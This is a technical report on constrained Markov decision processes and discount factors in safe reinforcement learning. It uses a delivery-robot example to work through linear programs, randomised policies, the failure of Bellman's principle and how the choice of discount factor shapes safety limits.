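# Discounted Return and Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

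## Discounted return and the constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (any program or machine that makes decisions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the designer chooses it to measure progress on the task. Many tasks have side effects that are hard to capture in the same number. A delivery robot should be quick, but its operator may also want to limit near misses with pedestrians. Constrained reinforcement learning measures such side effects with a second signal, the cost, and the agent maximises reward while keeping the cost under a limit that the operator sets in advance.

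The standard way to formalize this problem is as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has rewards but no constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls the CMDP the prevalent formalism of recent years and credits it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book.

### States, policies and return

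An MDP runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent observes a state s_t, which contains everything from the past that matters for the future. It chooses an action a_t and receives a reward r_t that depends on the state and the action. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A policy π gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in a given state. A policy is stationary if these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the step number or earlier events. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards called a trajectory.

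The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

Return = r_0 + γ_r r_1 + γ_r² r_2 + γ_r³ r_3 + …

The task discount factor γ_r is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ_r^t. The starting state, the policy and the environment all involve chance, so the same policy yields different returns on different runs. The objective is therefore to maximise the expected return J_R(π), which is the average return over the trajectories generated by π.

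For example, a delivery robot might have one state and two actions, "fast" with reward 2 and "slow" with reward 1, with γ_r = 0.9. If the robot always drives fast, its return is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, a geometric series that sums to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If it always drives slowly, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it picks "fast" with probability p at every step, its average reward per step is 1 + p, so its expected return is 10(1 + p).

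The value function V(s) is the expected return of a policy when the trajectory starts in state s, and J_R is the average of V over the possible starting states. Values at neighbouring states constrain one another. Everything after the first reward is itself a return, delayed by one step, so it enters with weight γ_r:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ_r Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. For the robot that always drives fast, it becomes V = 2 + 0.9V, which gives V = 20 without computing an infinite sum. An algorithm can also find V by substituting a guess into the right-hand side, then substituting the result, and so on. A first guess of 0 gives 2, then 3.8, then 5.42, and the distance to 20 shrinks by a tenth each time. The distance is guaranteed to shrink in this way for any γ_r below 1, and many learning algorithms rely on this.

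To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, replace the average over actions by a maximum:

V_opt(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ_r Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_opt(s′) ]

We can compare actions one state at a time instead of searching over whole plans. In the example, "fast" is the better action because 2 + 0.9V_opt is greater than 1 + 0.9V_opt.

### What the discount factor does

The simplest reason for discounting is that an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value. Without discounting, always fast and always slow both earn an infinite total, so the totals don't show that one policy earns twice as much per step as the other. With γ_r below 1 and no reward larger than r_max, the return cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ_r). An alternative is to maximise the average reward per step, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement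 learning*, trace to Howard's work of 1960. This criterion separates the two policies (2 against 1), but Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) observe in *Reinforcement Learning* that it does not distinguish a policy that earns a large amount early on from one that does not if their long-run averages are the same.

Discounting also sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans. The weights 1, γ_r, γ_r², … add up to 1/(1 − γ_r), which is the usual measure of the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for a factor of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. This measure is rough, since at 0.9 the first ten steps carry only about 65% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, the ε-effective horizon, which is the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. For a factor of 0.9 and ε of 5%, it is 29 steps.

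Mathematical convenience is of little help in choosing a value for γ_r. That choice requires interpreting the factor, and Kaelbling and colleagues mention two possible interpretations, an interest rate and a probability of living another step.

On the first reading, a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, as money is. Dewanto and Gallagher give the matching interest rate as (1 − γ_r)/γ_r per step, or about 11% for a discount factor of 0.9. This reading suits commercial problems, but it is much less clear that it suits people's preferences in general. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a fixed discount factor has worked well in games and other well-defined tasks, but nobody has established it as a model of people's general preferences.

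Interpreting the discount factor as a survival probability is more exact. Suppose the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ_r, regardless of what the agent has done. The agent then receives the reward at step t only if the process has survived t chances to end, which happens with probability γ_r^t. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards therefore equals the expected discounted return. The process lasts 1/(1 − γ_r) steps on average, which is the same as the effective horizon.

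This lets an engineer calculate the discount factor from how long a system is likely to last. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ_r^175,000 ≈ 0.7, which gives a factor near 0.999998. At the same decision rate, a factor of 0.9 would describe a machine with an 8% chance of lasting through its first day. The robot example uses 0.9 to keep the arithmetic short, but long-lived equipment needs values very close to 1.

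The survival reading holds only if the chance of stopping does not depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant factor may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. Accidents are such a case, so the condition matters for safety. If driving fast can wreck the robot, its chance of surviving the next step is lower when it drives fast than when it drives slowly, and no single γ_r can represent both chances. The designer has to model the wreck explicitly, as a state that the robot cannot leave and in which it receives no reward.

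The choice of factor can also change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses once among three routes and then follows the chosen one for ever. The first route gives a reward of 2 per step after a short delay, the second gives 10 after a longer delay, and the third gives 11 after one step more than the second. With a factor of 0.9, the returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second route is best. With a factor of 0.2, the first route is best. These numbers imply that the second route overtakes the first at a factor of about 0.58, and the third overtakes the second at 10/11, or about 0.91. Dewanto and Gallagher report the general result, which Smallwood identified in 1966. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the range of discount factors splits into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval one policy stays optimal.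 A small change in the factor therefore often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but near a boundary it can switch the agent to different behaviour.

### Costs, limits and the constrained problem

A CMDP adds to the MDP a cost function, a second discount factor and a limit. The cost c_t is a non-negative number that depends on the state and the action, as the reward does, and marks events that the designer regards as unsafe or unwanted. The cost return of a trajectory is its discounted sum,

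Cost return = c_0 + γ_c c_1 + γ_c² c_2 + …

and its expectation under a policy is J_C(π). The safety discount factor γ_c does for costs what γ_r does for rewards. The two are often equal but need not be, and unequal factors can change what a limit allows. The cost limit d is the largest value of J_C that the operator will accept. The constrained problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

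A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. A problem may have several cost functions, such as one for near misses and another for battery wear, each with its own limit. A feasible policy must then stay within all the limits.

The meaning of J_C depends on how the designer defines the cost. If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, J_C is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. If the cost is 1 only when the agent enters a failure state it cannot leave, Kushwaha and colleagues note that J_C is essentially the discounted probability of failure, and d is an upper bound on that probability.

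Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, including limits that must hold at every step or with certainty. They attribute the popularity of the expected cumulative form to its similarity to the ordinary value function. For a fixed policy, the cost return satisfies a Bellman equation with c in place of r, so the methods that estimate reward returns can also estimate cost returns. However, J_C is an average, so a feasible policy can still exceed the limit on individual runs.

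Unlike an ordinary MDP, a CMDP may have no allowed policy. If every action available to the robot carried a cost of at least 0.5 per step, then with γ_c at 0.9 no policy could bring J_C below 5, so a limit of 4 would be impossible to meet. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) treats the search for any feasible policy as a separate problem, the feasibility problem. Kushwaha and colleagues, like much of the literature, assume that a feasible policy exists, but in practice an operator who sets several limits at once cannot assume this.

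The constraint also makes the choice of policy depend on where runs start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that an ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. A CMDP has a fixed distribution of starting states, and its limit applies to the expected cost averaged over that distribution. Suppose that half of all runs begin in a crowded street and half in an empty one. A policy with an expected cost of 8 from the first and 0 from the second averages 4, so it is feasible for a limit of 4. If all runs began in the crowded street, the same policy would have an expected cost of 8, twice the limit.

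As in ordinary MDPs, the agent does not need to remember past events. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which predates Altman's book, covers discounted problems with countably many states and several inequality constraints. It proves that if a feasible policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal, though that policy may have to randomise.

Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes, especially with the symbol γ_c. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) minimise a task cost instead of maximising a reward in *Sauté RL*, a method that tracks how much of the limit remains during a run. They write γ_c for the discount factor of that task cost and γ_l for the safety discount factor. From here on, this report uses γ_r for the task discount factor and γ_c for the safety discount factor, as in the survey by Wachi and colleagues.

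| Quantity | Symbol from here on | Wachi and colleagues | Kushwaha and colleagues | Sootla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task signal | reward r | reward r | reward r | task cost c, minimised |
| Task discount factor | γ_r | γ_r | γ | γ_c |
| Safety signal | cost c | cost c | costs c⁽ⁱ⁾ | safety cost l |
| Safety discount factor | γ_c | γ_c | γ | γ_l |
| Cost limit | d | ξ | d_i | d, the "safety budget" |

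### The running example in full

We now add a constraint to the delivery robot example. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot drives fast and 0 if it drives slowly. Both discount factors are 0.9, and the limit d is 4. A robot that picks "fast" with probability p has an average cost of p per step, so J_C = p/(1 − 0.9) = 10p. As before, J_R = 10(1 + p).

| Policy | Expected return J_R | Expected cost return J_C | Feasible for d = 4? |
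|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast with probability 0.4 | 14 | 4 | Yes |
| Always fast | 20 | 10 | No |

Under the survival reading, the robot has a 90% chance of continuing after each step, whatever it does. Its working life therefore averages ten steps, and the limit allows at most four fast steps per lifetime on average.

Feasible values of p run from 0 to 0.4. Return rises with p throughout this range, so the best choice is p = 0.4, at the limit. The unconstrained optimum, always fast, has a return 6 units higher, but its cost return is 2.5 times the operator's limit.

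## When maximising reward breaks a constraint

The delivery robot's operator has to give up some return to meet the limit, because the only policy that earns 20, always fast, is infeasible. In general, reward and constraint conflict when every policy with the highest J_R is infeasible. If a feasible policy ties for the highest return, there is no conflict. For example, if slow driving also earned 2 per step, all policies would earn 20, and always slow would do so with zero cost. The operator could then meet the limit without giving up any return. A learning algorithm that maximised only reward might still produce always fast, but a rule that broke ties in favour of feasible policies would prevent this.

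The agent has to sacrifice return to meet the constraint only if the lowest cost return among the highest-return policies exceeds the limit d. For the robot, this lowest cost return is 10, so a limit of 12 requires no sacrifice, but a limit of 4 does. The size of the sacrifice depends on which combinations of return and cost the agent can achieve.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The standard tool for this is the occupancy measure, which describes a policy by how it spends its time. Suppose that both discount factors have the same value γ. The occupancy measure ν(s,a) is the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a:

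ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the robot drives fast with probability p at every step, its occupancy measure is p for "fast" and 1 − p for "slow".

Each visit to a state-action pair at step t adds γ^t r(s,a) to the return. Collecting the visits to each pair gives

J_R = Σ ν(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ)

J_C = Σ ν(s,a) c(s,a) / (1 − γ)

where both sums run over all state-action pairs. Return and cost are therefore linear in the occupancy measure. They are usually not linear in the action probabilities, because a change of behaviour in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others.

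An agent cannot achieve every set of shares, since it has to get to a state before it can spend time there. If μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, the shares must satisfy, for every state s,

Σ_a ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ ν(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)

The left side is the discounted time spent in s. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, either by starting in s or by arriving from some state s′ one step earlier. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of all occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and corners. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that every point in it is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing the share of each action by the total share of its state recovers a policy from ν: π(a|s) = ν(s,a) / Σ_a′ ν(s,a′). In states the agent never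 reaches, the policy can choose any action.

The constrained problem is now a linear program, that is, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise Σ ν(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the flow equations above, ν(s,a) ≥ 0, and Σ ν(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ) d.

The robot's program has one unknown, the share x of fast driving. It maximises 10(1 + x) subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 10x ≤ 4, and the answer is x = 0.4, as before. Larger problems have one unknown for each state-action pair, and standard solvers take time that grows only polynomially with the size of the program. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the construction to countably many states, where the program has infinitely many unknowns and a computer has to approximate it. Even in the finite case, the program requires a complete list of states and known transition probabilities,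 which a robot in a real street does not have.

### The frontier of return against cost

Solving the program once for each value of d gives a frontier, the highest return available at each limit. For the robot it is

- 10 + d, for d from 0 to 10
- 20, for d above 10.

No policy can satisfy a negative limit, because costs cannot be negative. At each feasible limit, the return sacrificed is 20 minus the frontier's value. On the rising part of the frontier, the slope is 1, so each extra unit of permitted cost raises the maximum return by one unit. Lagrangian methods use this slope as the penalty per unit of cost. The frontier becomes flat at d = 10, where the constraint stops conflicting with reward maximisation.

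In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight pieces, never falls as d grows, and never gets steeper. The last property follows from mixing policies. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin before each run to choose which of two policies to use throughout it. The expected return and expected cost are then halfway between those of the two policies, and biased coins give the other points on the line between them. The frontier is therefore at least as high as the straight line between any two of its points. For example, if the coin selects "always fast" 40% of the time, the robot's expected return is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 and its expected cost is 4. These equal the averages for p = 0.4, although the individual runs look very different.

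### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The robot has only two deterministic stationary policies, always fast and always slow. Always fast violates the constraint, and always slow has a return of 10, compared with 14 for the best randomised policy that satisfies it. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does as well as the best randomised one, so randomising helps here only because of the constraint.

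The loss from ruling out randomisation can be as large as the problem allows. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of 0, so that only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns a reward of 1. One that starts on the left can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1. The constraint requires a second signal to have an expected value of at least 0. This signal is +1 for starting on the right, 0 for staying on the left and −1 for moving. If the probability β of starting on the left is above one half, an agent that starts there has to stay with probability at least (2β − 1)/β.

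With β just above one half, the best policy nearly always moves and has a return of almost 1, while the only feasible deterministic policy always stays and has a return of just under 0.5, the lowest any policy can have. The best probability of staying also depends on where runs begin. It is 2/3 at β = 0.75 and 1 at β = 1.

With one cost limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner, and a corner has at most as many non-zero unknowns as the program has constraints, not counting the requirement that shares be non-negative. This program has one constraint per state plus one for the cost limit. Every state the agent visits must have at least one action with a positive share, which leaves only one share for a second action in one state. Each further limit can add one more action.

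With a single randomised state, the robot still has to make a random choice at every step for ever. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policies need far fewer random choices, and that the number per trajectory depends on the number of constraints. The robot could drive fast for its first four steps, which gives a cost return of 3.439, then drive fast on the fifth step with probability 0.855, and drive slowly from then on. This policy also has an expected cost return of 4 and an expected return of 14, and it makes one random choice per run.

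The robot can do without the toss by driving fast on its first four steps and again on its seventh, which gives a cost of 3.97 and a return of 13.97. Both schedules require it to count steps, and both concentrate the risk at the start of the run. Whether this early risk is acceptable depends on who is near the depot when the robot sets out.

### Why a stationary policy is enough

With equal discount factors, none of these schedules can beat a stationary policy. Applying the division rule above to any policy's occupancy measure gives a stationary policy, even if the original policy depends on the past. The flow equations guarantee that both policies have the same occupancy measure, and J_R and J_C depend on nothing else. If the robot drives fast for four steps and then slowly forever, its discounted share of fast driving is 0.3439. A robot that drives fast with probability 0.3439 at every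 step has the same expected return (13.439) and the same expected cost (3.439). *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same equivalence for a much wider class of state spaces, including continuous ones.

The argument fails when rewards and costs have different discount factors, because a policy then has a different occupancy measure for each. In that case, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* guarantees only an optimal policy that is stationary from some step onward.

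### The optimum lies on the limit

When reward and constraint conflict, the best feasible policy has a cost return equal to the limit. Suppose its cost return were 3 where 4 is allowed. The operator could then mix in a small share of a policy with the highest unconstrained return. That would raise the expected return and keep the cost below 4, so the first policy was not the best feasible one.

When the constraint binds, the reward-maximising policy has a cost exactly at the limit, so any underestimate of the cost leads to a violation. Suppose that the limit is 4 and the robot's log misses one fast step in ten. The estimated cost return is then 9p instead of 10p, and an optimiser using this estimate chooses p = 4/9. The true cost is about 4.44, which exceeds the limit by 11%. Random errors also cause violations. If an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the optimiser will exceed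 the limit about half the time. With a limit of 12, the missed steps would not cause a violation, because even the always-fast policy has a true cost of only 10 and the constraint does not bind.

An operator can guard against such errors by aiming below the limit. With a target of 3.6, the optimiser that uses the faulty log chooses p = 0.4, and the true cost is exactly at the limit of 4. If the log is accurate, the optimiser chooses p = 0.36, and the margin reduces return by 0.4 units. This loss is the margin of 0.4 multiplied by the frontier's slope of 1, so the same margin reduces return more where the frontier is steeper.

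### How an average limit distributes risk

Because the limit covers only the average over starting states, the optimiser can distribute risk unevenly among them. Suppose that half of the robot's runs start in district A and half in district B, and that the robot never changes district. Slow driving earns a reward of 1 per step in both. Fast driving has a cost of 1 per step and earns a reward of 4 in A and 2 in B, perhaps because customers in A pay more for speed. Each unit of cost therefore adds 3 units of reward in A and 1 unit in B.

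With a discount factor of 0.9, always driving fast has a cost return of 10 from either district. If the robot drives fast with probability p_A in A and p_B in B, its average cost is 5p_A + 5p_B, and its extra reward over driving slowly everywhere is 15p_A + 5p_B. With an average limit of 4, the best plan drives fast only in A, as often as the limit allows, because each unit of cost adds more reward there than in B.

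| Rule | p_A | p_B | Expected cost from A | Expected cost from B | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Cost at most 4 from each district | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average cost at most 4, deterministic stationary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot earns 50% more reward under the averaged limit than under the separate limits, and it does so by doubling the expected cost of runs that start in A. An operator who monitors only the average cost will see 4 and find nothing wrong. The deterministic row shows how much reward ruling out randomisation can lose. Driving fast all the time in even one district brings the average cost to 5, so the robot has to drive slowly everywhere.

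The frontier for this problem has a slope of 3 up to d = 5, where the robot always drives fast in A, and a slope of 1 from there to d = 10. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 sacrifices 5 units of extra reward, and lowering it from 5 to 0 sacrifices the other 15. The first reductions in risk sacrifice less reward because the optimiser removes the least profitable risks first.

The robot's best behaviour in A also depends on the share of runs that start in B. If a fraction w of runs start in A and w is at least 0.4, the best p_A is 0.4/w. This is 0.8 when half the runs start in A and 0.4 when all of them do, so no single policy is best for both cases.

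### Why Bellman's principle fails

An algorithm for an ordinary MDP can choose actions one state at a time because of Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, a policy that is best from the start of a run is also best from every state it later reaches. The principle fails in the two-district example if every run begins at a depot, from which chance sends the robot to A or B, so that the districts are later states of the same run. This changes the numbers only by one extra step of discounting. The best policy from the depot drives fast in A with probability 0.8. If the problem began in A with the same limit of 4, that policy would be infeasible. If it began in B with that limit, always driving slowly would be feasible but would forgo 4 units of extra reward.

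The Bellman equation for a fixed policy still holds, but taking the maximum over actions in each state separately no longer works, because the risk the robot may take in district A depends on what it would have done in district B, even though it will not visit B on that run.

Haviv proved in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that this can happen even when the optimal policy is unique. His result concerns long-run frequencies instead of discounted sums, but the mechanism is the same. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) go through his example in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. From the starting state x, the process is equally likely to enter a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to reach a state y where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a safer region where the process earns 10 per step.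 Action b leads to a region where it earns 20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states.

The limit on the expected share of bad time is 12.5%. Measured from x, action b gives an average of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent must choose a. Measured from y, b gives only 10%, which is within the limit, and earns twice the reward of a. The agent must still reject b at y because of the 20% outcome, which it has already avoided by the time it reaches y.

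Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit as the process unfolds. The unlucky branch uses 0.5 × 20% = 10 of the allowed 12.5 percentage points. The remaining 2.5 points are left for the branch through y, which occurs half the time, so the limit at y becomes 2.5/0.5 = 5%. The optimal policy from x is also optimal from y under this residual limit. For the delivery robot, the same calculation gives a residual limit of 8 in A and 0 in B, and the policy in the first row of the table is optimal in each district under those limits.

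The repair is mathematically sound, but it can produce indefensible limits. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has a small chance of winning a lottery and wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings. Going broke after such a rare win barely changes the average, so the residual limit after a win permits anything.

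Haviv proposes requiring the limit to hold on every sample path, meaning on each individual run with probability one. This restores the principle but makes his example infeasible, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore argue for limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, that would mean constraining the two regions beyond y and leaving out the one that runs enter by chance alone. The right choice would then be b.

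Another approach sets a limit at every point the agent can reach. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does this for agents that cannot observe the full state, and proves that one-step Bellman updates then preserve optimality and compliance with the limits. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision* (2023) keeps the overall constraint and recasts the problem as a zero-sum game, which leads to Lagrangian methods.

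The choice between these formulations depends on what the limit is for. If d is a budget for insurance claims across a fleet, the average is the right quantity to limit, and the extra reward of 12 is a real gain. If d is a limit promised to the people on each street, the operator needs separate limits and has to accept 8.

### Deterministic policies are hard to find

Some operators will not accept a policy that chooses actions at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds that predictable behaviour helps several agents coordinate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the problem of accountability, since a company may struggle to explain to a customer why what they saw was chosen at random.

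Ruling out randomisation makes the computation much harder. The linear program no longer applies, because mixing two deterministic policies generally gives a randomised one. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy for a constrained discounted problem is NP-hard, even when all the discount factors are equal. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

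The proof turns a known hard problem, deciding whether a network with N nodes has a Hamiltonian cycle, into a CMDP. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Each node becomes a state, and each outgoing link becomes an action that moves the agent along that link. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves a chosen starting node and 0 elsewhere, and γ is set to 1/2.

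A deterministic stationary policy takes the same link every time it visits a node, so it either returns to the start every m steps or never returns. If it returns, its value is 1 + γ^m + γ^2m + … = 1/(1 − γ^m). In a network of five nodes with γ = 1/2, a cycle through all of them has a value of 32/31, or about 1.032. A cycle of four nodes has a value of about 1.067, shorter cycles have higher values, and a route that never returns has a value of 1.

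One cost function is enough to identify the full cycle. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) sets the cost equal to the reward and requires a policy with a return of at least v and a cost return of at most v, where v = 1/(1 − γ^N). The first condition excludes routes that never return to the start, and the second excludes cycles that are too short. A deterministic stationary policy that meets both must return after exactly N steps. It cannot repeat a node on the way, because it would then loop forever without reaching the start. It therefore visits every node once, so any algorithm that finds the best deterministic policy also determines whether the network has a full cycle.

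A randomised policy can have the same value as a Hamiltonian cycle without following one. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) gives a five-node example in which the agent randomises only at node 1. With γ = 1/2, it takes a three-step cycle back to node 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it moves to node 2 and then back and forth between nodes 2 and 3 forever. The value V satisfies V = 1 + (1/4)(1/8)V, which gives 32/31, the same as the full cycle. The linear program can return this policy, which doesn't help find the cycle.

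For problems with a single constraint, McMahan gives an algorithm that finds a deterministic policy with nearly the highest return, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the accuracy required. The algorithm reverses the problem by minimising cost subject to a target return. The agent's state includes the return it still needs to reach the target, and after each action it assigns a new target to every possible next state. Rounding these targets keeps their number manageable, and the rounding errors affect only the return, so the policy still meets the cost limit.

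The main construction is for runs of fixed length, with an extension to infinite discounted problems. Its policies are deterministic but not stationary, since the agent must remember its current target. The guarantee also depends on having only one limit. In that case, the operator can easily find a feasible deterministic policy, if one exists, by minimising the cost as in an ordinary MDP and comparing the result with d. Finding such a policy is NP-hard when there are two limits on expected cost, and McMahan notes that no comparable approximation is possible.

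## How the discount factors change what a safety limit permits

How often the delivery robot can drive fast under its cost limit of 4 depends on the safety discount factor, γ_c. A robot that drives fast with probability p at every step has a cost return of p/(1 − γ_c), so the limit allows p to be as high as 4(1 − γ_c). The robot can therefore drive fast on 40% of steps at the factor of 0.9 used so far, but on only 4% at 0.99. At 0.5, it can drive fast all the time, because the cost return is then 2, which is below the limit. An engineer who raises γ_c from 0.9 to 0.99 without changing the limit d makes the safety requirement ten times as strict, perhaps unintentionally.

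Rescaling d can correct this. It cannot correct the way the factor treats harm that comes late in a run.

### Late harm counts for little

At a factor of 0.9, the weight of a cost halves about every 6.6 steps. Suppose the robot drives slowly for nine steps and then fast forever. Driving fast from the first step would give a cost return of 10, and the delay multiplies this by 0.9^9, so the total is 3.87. The policy is feasible, although 91 of the first 100 steps incur a cost.

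| Policy | Return | Cost return at γ_c = 0.9 | Costly steps in the first 100 | Long-run cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.4 | 14 | 4 | 40 on average | 0.4 |
| Slow for nine steps, then always fast | 13.87 | 3.87 | 91 | 1 |
| Fast for four steps, then always slow | 13.44 | 3.44 | 4 | 0 |

The three policies' returns differ by less than 0.6, as do their cost returns, but one policy incurs a cost on 4 of its first 100 steps and another on 91. Wachi and colleagues describe the mechanism as a remaining budget that grows by a factor of 1/γ_c after every step. After nine slow steps, the robot's budget has grown from 4 to 10.3, which is enough for it to drive fast forever.

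A stationary policy cannot follow the nine-step schedule here, because the robot has only one state, which is the same at every step. Most real tasks lack this protection. For example, if the state includes the battery level, a stationary policy can make the robot drive slowly on a full battery and fast on a low one, which has much the same effect.

The limit can be defended if the discount factor represents the robot's probability of surviving each step. If the robot really does stop working with probability 0.1 after each step, only 39% of robots reach the tenth step, and the average number of fast steps per lifetime is 3.87. The limit then restricts the actual average number of fast steps. But if the operator chose 0.9 because training worked well with it, and the robot runs for 100 steps, the people in the street are exposed to 91 fast steps.

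### The chance of any violation

For some harms, the operator cares more about whether any occur than about how many do. Suppose the cost is 1 at every unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than this number. A limit of 0.05 on the expected undiscounted cost therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 5%.

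With discounting, the guarantee is weaker. Let q be the probability that the first unsafe step comes at step H or earlier. Every run in which this happens has a cost return of at least γ_c^H, because the unsafe step alone contributes that much. So J_C is at least qγ_c^H, and for a feasible policy

q ≤ d/γ_c^H.

For γ_c = 0.99 and H = 500, the denominator is about 0.0066. A limit of 0.05 then gives a bound of about 7.6, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of violation over 500 steps, the operator would have to set d to about 0.00033.

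The bound cannot be tightened, because some policies reach it. For example, a robot that is safe for 500 steps and then certain to have exactly one accident has a cost return of 0.0066, so it satisfies a limit of 0.0066 even though its chance of an accident is 1.

The operator can tighten the bound by setting γ_c = 2^(−1/H) for a mission of H steps. A cost at step H then has half the weight of an immediate one, and the bound on the violation probability becomes 2d. For a 500-step mission, γ_c is about 0.9986, and a limit of d = 0.05 guarantees a violation probability of at most 10% over the mission.

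### When reward and cost have different factors

The operator need not raise the task discount factor at the same time. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give several reasons why one problem may contain unrelated discount factors. Money loses value at an interest rate, manufacturing costs fall as a firm gains experience, and components fail at their own rates. Similarly, a company may discount next year's revenue but see no reason to count next year's injuries less than today's.

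When the two discount factors differ, the robot can gain by changing when it takes risks. Driving fast at step t adds γ_r^t to its return and γ_c^t to its cost return, so it gains (γ_r/γ_c)^t units of return per unit of cost return. If the factors are equal, this ratio is always 1 and timing makes no difference. If γ_c is smaller than γ_r, the ratio grows with t and the robot gains by postponing its risks. If γ_c is larger, the ratio shrinks and the robot gains by taking them early.

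With γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.5 and a limit of 0.25 on the cost return, the best stationary policy drives fast with probability 0.125 and earns 11.25. The robot can earn more by driving slowly for three steps and fast from then on. Its cost return is then 0.5³ × 2 = 0.25, exactly at the limit, and its return is 10 + 0.9³ × 10 = 17.29. This is less than 3 below the unconstrained maximum of 20, although the robot is unsafe on every step after the third.

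With γ_c = 0.99 and a limit of 4, the best stationary policy drives fast on 4% of steps and earns a reward return of 10.4. A robot that drives fast for its first four steps and slowly afterwards has a cost return of 3.94 and earns 13.44. The rest of the limit allows a 6% chance of a fifth fast step, which raises the reward return to 13.48.

| γ_c | Limit d | Best stationary policy | Its return | Best policy of any kind | Its return |
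|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Fast with probability 0.125 | 11.25 | Slow for three steps, then always fast | 17.29 |
| 0.9 | 4 | Fast with probability 0.4 | 14 | Any schedule with a cost return of 4 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 4 | Fast with probability 0.04 | 10.40 | Fast for four steps, perhaps a fifth, then always slow | 13.48 |
| 0.99 | 40 | Fast with probability 0.4 | 14 | Fast for about 50 steps, then always slow | 19.95 |

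(The task discount factor is 0.9 throughout.)

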